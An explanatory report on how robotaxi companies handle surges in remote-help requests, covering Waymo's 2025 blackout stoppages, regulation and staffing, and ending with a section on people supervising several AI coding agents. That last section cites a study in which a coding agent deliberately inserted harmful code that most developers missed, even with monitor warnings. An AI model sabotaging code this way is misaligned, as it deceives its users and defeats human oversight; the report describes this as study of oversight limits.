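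Philip Koopman told Fortune that the event looked less like a failure of the cars' software than an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. Koopman thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the requests may have been badly managed. In Smith's experience, companies in this industry lack good systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are more than their staff can answer. Delays can then grow much longer than the staff shortage alone would cause.

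An assistant who answers requests in random order can take much longer to clear a line of stopped cars than one who starts at the front, even if both work equally hard. Suppose ten cars are stopped in a line, each has sent a request, and one assistant answers one request a minute. No car can move before the one in front. If the assistant starts with the front car, that car moves after a minute. If the assistant answers in random order, the front car waits five and a half minutes on average, holding up the other nine. Any answers already sent to cars further back may be out of date by the time those cars reach the junction, so they may have to ask again.

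Smith labelled this as speculation and listed other possibilities, including that the cars rejected the assistants' recommendations. Experts told Axios they suspected that a loss of cellular service had cut the cars off from the assistants. A Waymo spokesperson partly agreed at the time, telling Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its January account to regulators, Waymo mentioned only the number of requests.

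These explanations could all be true at once. Cautious rules could have produced the requests, a late suspension could have kept cars on the road to send more, and bad ordering and a weak signal could both have delayed the answers.

### What the public figures can separate

A complete loss of contact is the easiest explanation to rule out. Waymo saw a surge in requests, so at least some reached it. The connection may still have been patchy.

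The figures also suggest that the cars could handle at least some dark signals, since they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Not every crossing went well, and the Taxi Workers Alliance cites press reports of Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping. Most of the cars that stopped were physically able to move, since they later drove on by themselves. Those stuck at a dark signal may have needed only a "yes" from an assistant. That fits Waymo's explanation well, and it means that much of the load on the assistants may have come from requests the cars did not need to send.

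Koopman's criticism can be checked against Waymo's own timeline, which shows about 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. Waymo said it didn't stop at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. It has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. If it needed one, its staff probably noticed the surge later than they could have.

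One car in the way at 2:20 pm would have been a weak reason to suspend a whole fleet in a city that gets six reports on a normal Saturday. The case for suspension was much stronger by 5 pm, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate how many stoppages a suspension at 5:05 would have prevented, because the company has not published stoppages by the hour. Reports peaked after 5:55, which suggests that an earlier suspension would have taken an hour or two to help.

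The public record does not show whether the problem was a shortage of assistants or poor triage, though rough sums make a simple shortage look doubtful. Suppose all 1,593 stoppages fell between 5 and 8 pm. With about 70 assistants on duty nationwide, the number Waymo gave in February 2026, the team could have spent nearly eight minutes on each stoppage. Checking whether a junction is clear should take much less time. Even if the cars had requested a check at all 7,000 dark signals in those three hours, the team would have had 1.8 minutes for each.

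These sums leave out the assistants' work for other cities. One car may also have sent several requests from the same junction, and requests that arrive within a few minutes of each other cause a queue even if the hourly total is manageable. Fewer people may have been working in December. Still, if 70 people were available, the number of dark signals alone does not explain the delays. Slow connections, long or repeated requests, or poor triage probably contributed.

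A photograph from that evening suggests a problem with triage or something like it. It shows at least ten Waymo cars lined up on Broadway, approaching a junction where that street has a stop sign and no traffic light, so a dark signal there cannot have been the cause. Mark Gruberg, the taxi driver who wrote the Alliance's filing, recalled once getting stuck in an alley behind five Waymo cars because the first would not make a turn. If something similar happened on Broadway, helping one car might have freed the rest. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had since created what SFCTA calls a "triage-type" system for prioritising operational problems. This is only weak evidence that the old arrangement was inadequate, because a company would probably make such a change after any bad night.

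### Fleets that stopped for other reasons

Among the fleet stoppages of recent years, only the blackout comes with direct evidence that slow help kept cars stopped.

| Event | What stopped the cars | Evidence of overloaded helpers |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Dark signals, then slow confirmations | Waymo reported a surge and slow answers |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | A system failure | Passengers struggled to reach support |
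| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Gridlock, then flat batteries | None published |
| San Francisco, 18 November 2026 | Flooded streets | One rider could not reach support |
| San Francisco, Cruise cars, August 2023 | Lost connections, according to Cruise | None published |

When over a hundred cars stopped in Wuhan, police blamed a "system failure." Passengers had trouble reaching support. The stoppage evidently overloaded the support staff, but it would have happened even if they had all been idle.

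More staff might not have ended the stoppage sooner. The police explanation, "system failure", could refer to a central server, the network or the software in each car. If a server failed, extra remote operators could not have got the cars moving until engineers repaired it. If each car needed its own restart, more operators could have worked through a queue of a hundred restarts much faster. Either way, passengers needed people to answer the phone and tell them how to get out safely, which was a separate job from restarting the cars.

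After the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds leaving the area, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove away when the traffic cleared, but others had drained their batteries while idling and needed a tow, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

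Waiting therefore changed what kind of help a car needed. For the first hour or so, a boxed-in car with a charged battery needed only space to move. Once the battery was flat, it needed a truck, which had to get through the same traffic. Queueing models allow for repairs that take longer after a delay, and this fleet is a clear real-world example. A remote assistant could have done little at either stage, but could have helped earlier by sending cars out of the area before the roads filled up.

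Accounts differ on whether the robotaxis helped cause the jam or were just caught in it. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state that they had struggled even before the fireworks and then stopped in traffic lanes, trapping shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Uber blamed Waymo for several obstructions in a letter to the city, but the two companies compete for passengers. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, noted that more people than expected had come, many in their own cars.

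Both are probably true. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, described a line of robotaxis in which the first car can't determine how to proceed and the rest turn into "paperweights". A jam that starts with human drivers can get worse this way. But nobody has published figures on requests to Waymo's assistants that night, so the event is evidence only of a shared failure.

Rain caused the stoppages of 18 November 2026. At about 10:20 am, a Waymo car halted on Oak Street in front of water spouting from a manhole. The woman who filmed it complained that it had stopped in the shallowest of the flooded lanes, one of the few that other drivers could still use. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a rider whose car had pulled over about ten times during an hour and a half crossing the city. The rider could no longer connect to support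 and guessed that too many people were calling at once.

That guess is the only sign of overload, and the passenger could not have told overload from a bad phone connection. The ride does show how a better fallback state can reduce disruption. The car on Oak Street stopped in a lane and blocked it, while the car on this ride kept pulling over and setting off again. Its passenger had a miserable journey, but a car at the kerb holds up far fewer people than one stopped in the only shallow lane.

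This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, the first difficulties came well before 10:20, by the rider's account. Five days later, with more storms and very high tides forecast, the company paused service in advance, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported.

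San Francisco had seen robotaxis stop in groups before. In the months before regulators approved full commercial driverless taxi service in August 2023, the city's transport and fire officials flagged dozens of reports of stalled robotaxis blocking traffic. In June 2022, several cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped at one junction and blocked it for a couple of hours. The day after the regulators' vote, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district. Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival across the city.

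If Cruise was right about North Beach, the festival used up the network capacity the cars depended on, so the helpers may have had plenty of time but no way to reach the cars. A company watching only its cars and staff could easily miss this, because the festival had no direct effect on how the cars drove.

### What the waiting times would settle

Waymo has not published how long its cars stood still during the blackout. At a January hearing, its lawyer said even the number of stopped cars was confidential, and the judge asked how it was confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company cited trade secrets. Waymo released the number of stoppages three weeks later, but in March it still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

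This makes a large difference. The average number of cars stopped at any moment equals the rate of stoppages multiplied by their average length (Little's law in queueing theory). The 1,593 stoppages occurred over eleven hours, or about 2.4 a minute.

| Average length of a stoppage | Total time stopped | Cars stopped at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (the minimum) | 53 hours | 5 |
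| 5 minutes | 133 hours | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 266 hours | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 797 hours | 72 |

The published figures are consistent with either five or 72 cars being stopped at once across a third of San Francisco. Five would be a nuisance, while 72 could block many of the city's main junctions. The evening was worse than the average. If half of the stoppages fell between 5 and 8 pm and lasted ten minutes each, about 44 cars were stopped at any moment in those three hours.

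A log of each request would do more, because it would show where the time went.

| Where a stopped car lost most of its time | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Before the request reached the remote centre | A weak connection |
| In the queue, with every assistant busy on useful requests | Too few assistants for the surge |
| In the queue, while assistants were idle or answering cars that could not move | Poor triage |
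| While an assistant was working on the request | Hard questions or slower work under pressure |
| After the answer | Blocked roads, or a car that rejected the advice |

Each explanation also calls for a different remedy. A second mobile network would fix the first problem but do nothing for the third. Hiring more assistants would help with the second but might not help with the last.

The same log could show whether the fleet was stable. If the backlog was already shrinking at 5:50 pm, the suspension only sped up the recovery. If it was still growing, because waiting cars were blocking others or because the assistants took longer to give each answer as the queue lengthened, the fleet might have stayed stuck until the power came back.

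## Staffing, service suspension and rules for surges

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant. By November the fleet had passed 4,400 cars. If 70 assistants were still on duty, each would have had about 63 cars. Keeping the February ratio would have taken about 103 assistants.

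Waymo's assistants work as a pool, so we can't learn much from either ratio about a surge in one city. Suppose the 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout area had all sent a request at once, and each request took a minute to answer. The 70 assistants could have answered them all in about 12 minutes. If each assistant had looked after a fixed group of 43 cars, only about 19 assistants would have been responsible for cars in the area, and they would have needed 43 minutes. If a fault stopped all 3,000 cars, answering their requests would take 43 minutes under either arrangement.

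The ratio also doesn't show how busy the assistants already are. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles an hour for each assistant on duty. If assistants spent half their time on requests and each request took 30 seconds, the cars would be making one about every 6 miles. If each took five minutes, it would be one about every 57 miles. Human Progress, a website, argues that 70 people could cover 3,000 cars only if the cars handled most situations by themselves. That is probably right, but on an ordinary evening those people could still have a lot of spare time or almost none.

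### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff help their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office. They were more willing to describe what happens when help is short or unavailable. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that a truck should still be safe if it gets no answer, because it would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The table compares this with the other companies' replies.

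| Company | Preparation for high demand or lost help |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Trucks make a safe manoeuvre if nobody answers |
| May Mobility | A small team in one centre, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work |
| Motional | One centre, with field staff for problems that remote staff cannot solve |
| Nuro | Vehicles go to a safe state if they lose their connection |
| Tesla | A queue of requests, and remote driving at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
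| Waymo | Staffing based on forecasts, and four centres that can take over each other's work |
| Zoox | Live monitoring of how busy staff are, with fewer robotaxis, more staff or transfers between centres if needed |

Only Zoox's letter describes load shedding based on the workload of remote staff. Workload is a sensible trigger because it rises in any surge, including one whose cause nobody foresaw. The letter does not say how busy staff must be before the company acts, or how quickly it can take cars off the road.

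Tesla's remote driving could clear a blocked lane without waiting for a field team. But it takes one operator's full attention, and the software checks the connection quality before allowing it. In a blackout that also weakens the mobile network, remote driving might not be available for the cars that need it.

Waymo answers doubts about its staffing by saying that it plans for demand. According to its letter, the company tracks requests by city and time of day and combines them with forecasts of trips and mileage. Waymo also says that its cars now make fewer requests per mile and that staffing will change as this continues. Such forecasts can prepare a company for a busy Friday evening but would not predict a fire at a substation. If better cars lead Waymo to employ fewer assistants per car, it will also have fewer people available when a shared failure occurs.

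The letter also suggests why the blackout was so demanding. Cars normally resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers, but at dark signals they waited for an answer. Suppose assistants normally have to answer only one request in ten. If every request then needs an answer, their work rises tenfold with no change in the number of requests, and an alarm that counts only requests would not detect the increase.

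The pool is also smaller for difficult problems. Waymo assigns each request to someone certified for that type of task. A senior group called the Event Response Team deals with collisions, police and towing, and all its members are in the United States. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, so if each shift has the same split, at most about 35 of the 70 on duty could handle these cases. Waymo has also told regulators that over 100 experts are on call for major incidents. They may help coordinate the response, but they can shorten the queue of requests from cars only if they are certified to answer them.

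Markey's report focuses more on transmission delays, which averaged between about 80 and 300 milliseconds one way. These could matter a great deal for someone driving a car remotely, but a two-minute wait in a queue is about 400 times as long as the longest average.

Faster answers can also be wrong. The report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The incident shows that a car's software will not always catch a person's mistake, though it is not evidence that the assistant was rushed.

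### Cutting air traffic when a computer fails

Air traffic control centres reduce traffic when a computer fails, rather than keeping enough spare staff to do all its work by hand.

On 28 August 2023, a British system that processes flight plans received one it could not interpret, because two points far apart on the route had the same code. The system shut down, and so did its backup when it processed the same plan. Controllers could still see and direct aircraft, but staff had to enter new flight plans by hand, which was much slower. The centres already had about four hours of flight data stored. When engineers could not fix the fault quickly, the air traffic service restricted the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

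An air traffic control centre near Washington had a computer failure on 15 August 2015. A software upgrade had let controllers save customised display windows, and the saved settings eventually filled the available memory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) slowed traffic in the region, and airlines delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights.

Load shedding worked in both cases because most of the waiting took place on the ground. An aircraft at a gate needs no help from an en-route controller, and those already in the air land within hours, so controllers have fewer aircraft to handle soon after they restrict departures. Passengers face long delays, but nobody has to direct more aircraft than they can manage.

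The British failure also shows the limits of a spare system. The backup ran the same software as the main system, so the same flight plan stopped both. Waymo's four centres protect it against a power cut at any one of them, but might not against a fault in software that all four use.

### Suspending a fleet that is already on the road

Robotaxis, unlike grounded aircraft, are still in the way after their company suspends service, and where it sends them can greatly affect how often they need help. Suppose each of the 829 cars in the blackout area had to cross six dark junctions to reach a depot and asked for help at one junction in ten. Bringing them all back would create about 500 more requests. If each car crossed only one junction before it parked, there would be about 83. Parking nearby would therefore reduce demand faster, provided there is space at the kerb. Cars with passengers would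 also need somewhere safe to let them out.

Keeping cars off the road from the start helps even more, as Waymo's suspension before the second storm of November 2026 did. This is closer to holding aircraft at the gate. But it depends on a warning, and a company that suspends service for every forecast storm will lose money and leave people without rides on days when nothing goes wrong. A blackout usually gives no warning, so the company needs to decide beforehand what rise in requests or waiting times will make it suspend service.

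The legal idea of a safe stop, called a minimal risk condition, does not resolve Bryant Walker Smith's objection to cars pausing in live traffic lanes. The California DMV's *Express Terms*, the January 2026 draft of new state rules, defined it only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

### California's new rules

The new autonomous vehicle rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to respond to calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it.

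Meeting the 30-second limit should be fairly cheap. Even counting time on hold, the dispatchers' calls to Waymo during the blackout would have filled only about half of one person's time. If such calls arrived at random, three people with no other duties could answer about 98% of them immediately. Calls would be more clustered in a real emergency, and one company may have to serve several cities at once, but a separate phone team would still be small compared with the staff needed to answer every car. Callers would get through faster, but the car would move sooner only if the person on the phone could do something about it.

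The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the draft rule prohibited driverless cars from operating in the restricted area. After comments that this went beyond state law, the department changed the definition to require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. According to the DMV's announcement, cars inside must still leave, and the department may restrict or suspend the permits of companies whose cars don't. An instruction sent within two minutes may achieve very little for a car boxed in by traffic. It could even add to the queue of help requests if the car needs help on the way out.

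The rules set standards for remote staff but seem to let companies decide how many to employ. The DMV's announcement mentions licences, permits and training but no minimum staffing ratio. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that an earlier draft required special permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The final version requires them only for remote drivers, and assistants need a valid driver's licence. These standards may improve assistants' answers, but even well-trained assistants can have long queues of requests.

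### Stoppages that the new reports will leave out

Companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization". According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the term applies only when a driverless car has stopped in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs a person to retrieve or drive it, at the scene or remotely.

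Most of the stoppages in the blackout would therefore not count, however long they lasted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. At most about 63 of the 1,593 would appear in the new reports. Even so, the committee uses the blackout as an example of immobilisation, though it notes that the cars eventually completed their trips.

The reports will still be useful for the cars they cover. They must state how many minutes each car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from the same company were immobilised at once. This should help regulators recognise a shared failure, but they would need a log of each request for help to tell whether slow help caused it.

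The DMV can now also order a company to run fewer cars, or restrict where and when they operate. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. A smaller fleet means fewer requests in the next shared failure. But an order that comes after an investigation will not help during the failure, when the company has to cut demand within minutes.

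### A staffing ratio that lawmakers dropped

California's legislature considered a fixed staffing ratio in SB 1246. The bill initially required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis, according to an April analysis, the Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Later amendments relaxed this to one for every five, according to another analysis, also titled *SB 1246*. The final version was signed on 30 September, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The summary in the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* mentions no ratio.

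A ratio of one assistant to three cars across Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 would have put 1,000 assistants on duty. They could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in the blackout area in about a minute. On an ordinary day, however, if the original 70 assistants were busy half the time, 1,000 doing the same work would be busy 3.5% of the time. Even at one to five, assistants would be busy less than 6% of the time, and bored supervisors can be slow to react.

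The research does not establish one correct ratio of assistants to cars. The Senate committee found recommendations ranging from one assistant for every two cars to one for every twelve. It cites a recent study that favoured five to seven cars per person and warned that performance could suffer if a surge came when one person had nine. But participants in that study monitored simulated cars, whereas Waymo's assistants only answer requests. A person who only answers requests might be able to serve many more cars, provided the requests do not all come at once.

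Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* calls the ratio arbitrary and objects that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike. The second objection is fair, because driving a car takes far more attention than responding to its requests for guidance. But it doesn't justify letting companies choose their own staffing without any test. A rule could require a company to clear a burst of requests of a given size within a set time, and let it decide whether to use more people, better software or fewer cars.

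The bill's limits for field staff changed too. The April version gave technicians 10 minutes to reach an incident, while the amended version gave them 20 minutes and required them to meet this limit at least 90% of the time. A company could meet this yearly target despite a shared failure. If it had 1,000 incidents in a year and its technicians were late only for the 60 that happened on one night, they would have arrived on time for 94% of them.

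Reaching 60 cars in one night would take a sizeable team. If the incidents were spread over three hours and each took a technician 45 minutes, including travel, an average of 15 technicians would be busy at any time. The Senate committee found little information about how many technicians Waymo has or how quickly they arrive.

The final law relies more on penalties. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that companies face a fine if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 and adds that the law requires stronger operator support from 2028. The fine encourages good triage by giving companies a reason to help those cars first, but 30 minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait.

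According to Cortese's summary, companies must also tell local authorities the location and condition of their vehicles during a system-wide failure. This might help more than the fine while the failure is happening, because dispatchers could send ambulances around blocked streets without phoning the company about each car.

### Limits on drones and on Chinese robotaxis

American drone rules have been stricter about how many machines one person may control. The FAA's standard rules for small drones allow a pilot to fly only one at a time without a waiver. In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, which would limit some parcel-delivery companies to 100 active drones.

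If a company's fleet is limited to 100 drones, no more than 100 can ever be waiting for help. A staffing ratio of one person to 20 drones doesn't limit the total, but it keeps the backlog per person from growing as the company expands. Neither limits how long a drone waits unless the rule also accounts for how long each problem takes to solve.

China has used both staffing ratios and permits to control robotaxis. Human Progress reports that regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, but have since loosened the requirement. After the Wuhan stoppage, the authorities halted new permits. This limits how many more cars the next failure could affect, but doesn't protect those already on the road.

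### Plans that grow with the fleet

In February 2026, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) urged state regulators to require an emergency plan from each company, with stricter requirements for larger fleets and service areas. Companies would have to consult local agencies, tell them how many cars stop, where and for how long, and update the plan as they expand. SFMTA also wants companies to test their plans in discussion exercises and, where requested, on the road.

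The city's main concern is a larger emergency, such as an earthquake, with many more driverless cars on the streets. It wants the state to require plans for this because it finds companies most cooperative while they are waiting for a permit decision. Plans could reduce both the backlog and the harm it causes, but an untested plan is weak evidence that it will do either.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Public evidence from a surge |
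|---|---|---|
| Staffing based on forecasts | Backlog | Long waits in the blackout |
| Suspending service | Backlog, after a delay | Incident reports peaked after the suspension |
| Marking blackout areas for cars | Backlog | None published |
| Cutting robotaxi numbers when staff are busy | Backlog | None published |
| Answering emergency crews within 30 seconds | Effects | None published |
| Directing cars out of emergency areas | Effects | None published |
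| Fines for blocking emergency crews | Effects | None published |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Both | Requested by San Francisco |

Call records from two days in 2026 could fill some of these gaps. State law required a dedicated phone line for emergency crews from 1 July, three days before the fireworks gridlock in San Francisco and months before the November floods. The records would show whether companies answered more quickly on those days than they had in the blackout.

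Waymo could also test its staffing without stopping any cars. Its assistants already train on recordings of real events, so the company could replay the requests from the blackout to a full shift at their original pace. It could then repeat the exercise with half the staff, or with twice as many requests, and measure how long the queue took to clear. This would show how large a burst the assistants can handle before they fall behind, though it would not reproduce a weak mobile network or a blocked street.

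## People supervising several AI software agents

One person can run several AI coding agents at once, each in its own session with its own task, and attend to whichever one stops. One agent might add a page to a website while another fixes a bug and a third writes tests. An agent stops when it finishes, hits an error, or needs an answer or permission. The person responds, checks any finished work and assigns the next task.

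Most people who supervise several agents run only a few at once. In usage data from a large population of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office tasks, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week (*The Shift to Agentic AI*). Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who were very experienced with parallel agents, and eight of them usually ran three (*ParallelPilot*).

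These developers mostly opened extra sessions to avoid sitting idle while one agent worked. That uses up the spare time a supervisor needs when several agents stop at the same time. One developer who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

### How the earlier terms apply

| | Delivery drone | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | How long it flies acceptably without attention | How long it does useful work without attention |
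| Interaction time | Understanding the problem and redirecting the drone | Recalling the task, then answering a question or checking the work |
| Fallback state | Hovering until the battery runs low | Pausing, or doing parts of the task that don't need the answer |
| Failure with an alarm | Lost radio link | Error message or unanswered question |
| Failure without an alarm | Drifting off course unnoticed | Finished work that is wrong |

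Usage data give a rough idea of neglect time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. For a 45-second turn, the basic fan-out formula would allow four agents if each stop took 15 seconds of attention, and two if each took 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. If agents ran that long between stops and each stop took five minutes of attention, the formula would allow ten.

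Turn length can badly overstate neglect time. An agent that misreads its task in the first minute and then works for another 44 minutes has a neglect time of one minute, but its logged turn lasts 45 minutes.

### Agents that mostly wait

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at the company logged six hours for every hour that employees worked, and it calls human attention the bottleneck. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), says that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person, but another account, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), describes the 80% as the share of session delays that came from waiting for people.

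In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) reads the study as showing that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits the first version better. If that version is right and the six hours include waiting, agents wait 4.8 hours and work 1.2 hours for every hour an employee works.

Software agents could reasonably spend 80% of their time waiting, whereas a drone fleet that hovered that much would need more supervisors or fewer drones. A paused agent uses few resources, so a person may want more sessions open than they can keep up with, so that one is ready whenever they are free. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

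Waiting causes problems if the supervisor forgets what the agent was doing. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one window, they could no longer remember or find what they had asked for in another. Interaction time then grows with the length of the wait, which is one way a group can get stuck with a large backlog. This is only an anecdote, but managing agents is becoming a larger part of people's work. At Anthropic, it rose from 10% to 22% of employees' work, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*.

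### Questions that agents can withdraw

A waiting software agent can sometimes solve its own problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer might already be in the company's records.

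The paper models the choice between searching and asking. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is in the records and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search has a 21% chance after one failure and an 8% chance after three, so the agent should eventually give up and ask. If the agent has other parts of the task left, it may do better to ask earlier, because the person can answer while it works.

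The paper's method for coordinating these choices reduced a combined measure of burden that includes delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The comparison used 864 invented cases in which the simulated person always answered correctly, so it provides little evidence of how well a tired person would do.

Agents that find the answer after asking can withdraw the question. This could make a burst easier to clear, because the queue shrinks even while the supervisor is busy. But the model assumes that each agent's search succeeds or fails independently of the others. If ten agents all need a decision that nobody wrote down, every search will fail and all ten questions will stay in the queue. The supervisor might still be able to answer once and send the reply to all ten, if the software shows that the questions are the same.

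Making agents ask for help less often also shortens the queue. In an example from the paper, customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable follow rules for when to involve a person, and the company can adjust these rules when it is short of staff. This form of load shedding is risky because an agent that guesses instead of asking may turn a visible request into a mistake that nobody notices.

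### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, unless the user turns this off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people who have seen enough requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says people are more likely to agree with a computer's decision if they see it before forming their own.

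The newsletter *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for these requests at 93%. That rate alone can't show that users are fatigued, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine. A company could find out more by occasionally inserting a harmless request that users ought to refuse.

Many users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

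That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer supervision. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so the 5% may leave out much of the supervising that newer users do. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without checking the quality of its work. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

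Each extra agent also makes it harder to watch and step in. Someone running five agents can follow only one session closely at a time, leaving the other four unwatched. Anthropic's figures count turns and sessions, not how many agents each person was running, so they can't show whether people with more agents catch fewer problems.

Agents do some of the supervision themselves by stopping to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps with problems the agent recognises, but not when it is confidently wrong.

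### Noticing which agent has stopped

The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting on a question nobody had seen. People most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had the same trouble.

Long and colleagues built a tool that planned which tasks could run in parallel, kept a record of each session and showed all the agents on one screen. Each agent had a card that blinked when the agent needed attention. They tested the tool with 16 other developers, most of them fairly new to parallel agents. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small coding tasks with the tool and another 20 minutes for six comparable tasks without it.

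| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Felt their interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. People noticed stopped agents far more reliably and got more done, but they felt only slightly more able, if at all, to correct an agent that was going wrong.

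The tool also planned the work, so it is unclear how much the blinking cards contributed. The planning probably mattered, since two of the six tasks changed the same file and another depended on an earlier one. The participants did not have to review or merge code, which may be the slowest part of the job in practice. The test also did not make several agents fail together. With about three agents running, even if all of them had stopped, only about three requests would have appeared on the screen, far fewer than in the bursts that trap a supervisor in the queueing models.

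### Finished work that is wrong

A supervisor who deals only with agents that ask for help will miss agents that finished with a bad result. Someone has to check the work to catch these, but agents write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for coding agents and about 5 for an adult reader. At those speeds, a person who read everything one agent wrote could keep that agent writing only 11% to 16% of the time.

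Agents also spend time running programs, so the real imbalance is smaller. Still, Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Checking that output would take longer than reading it.

People can miss serious problems even when the system warns them. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which a coding agent deliberately inserted harmful code, and 94% of the developers missed it. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. Minimal review was the most common reason for missing the sabotage, and it would let honest mistakes through too, although these may be easier to find than sabotage with a cover story.

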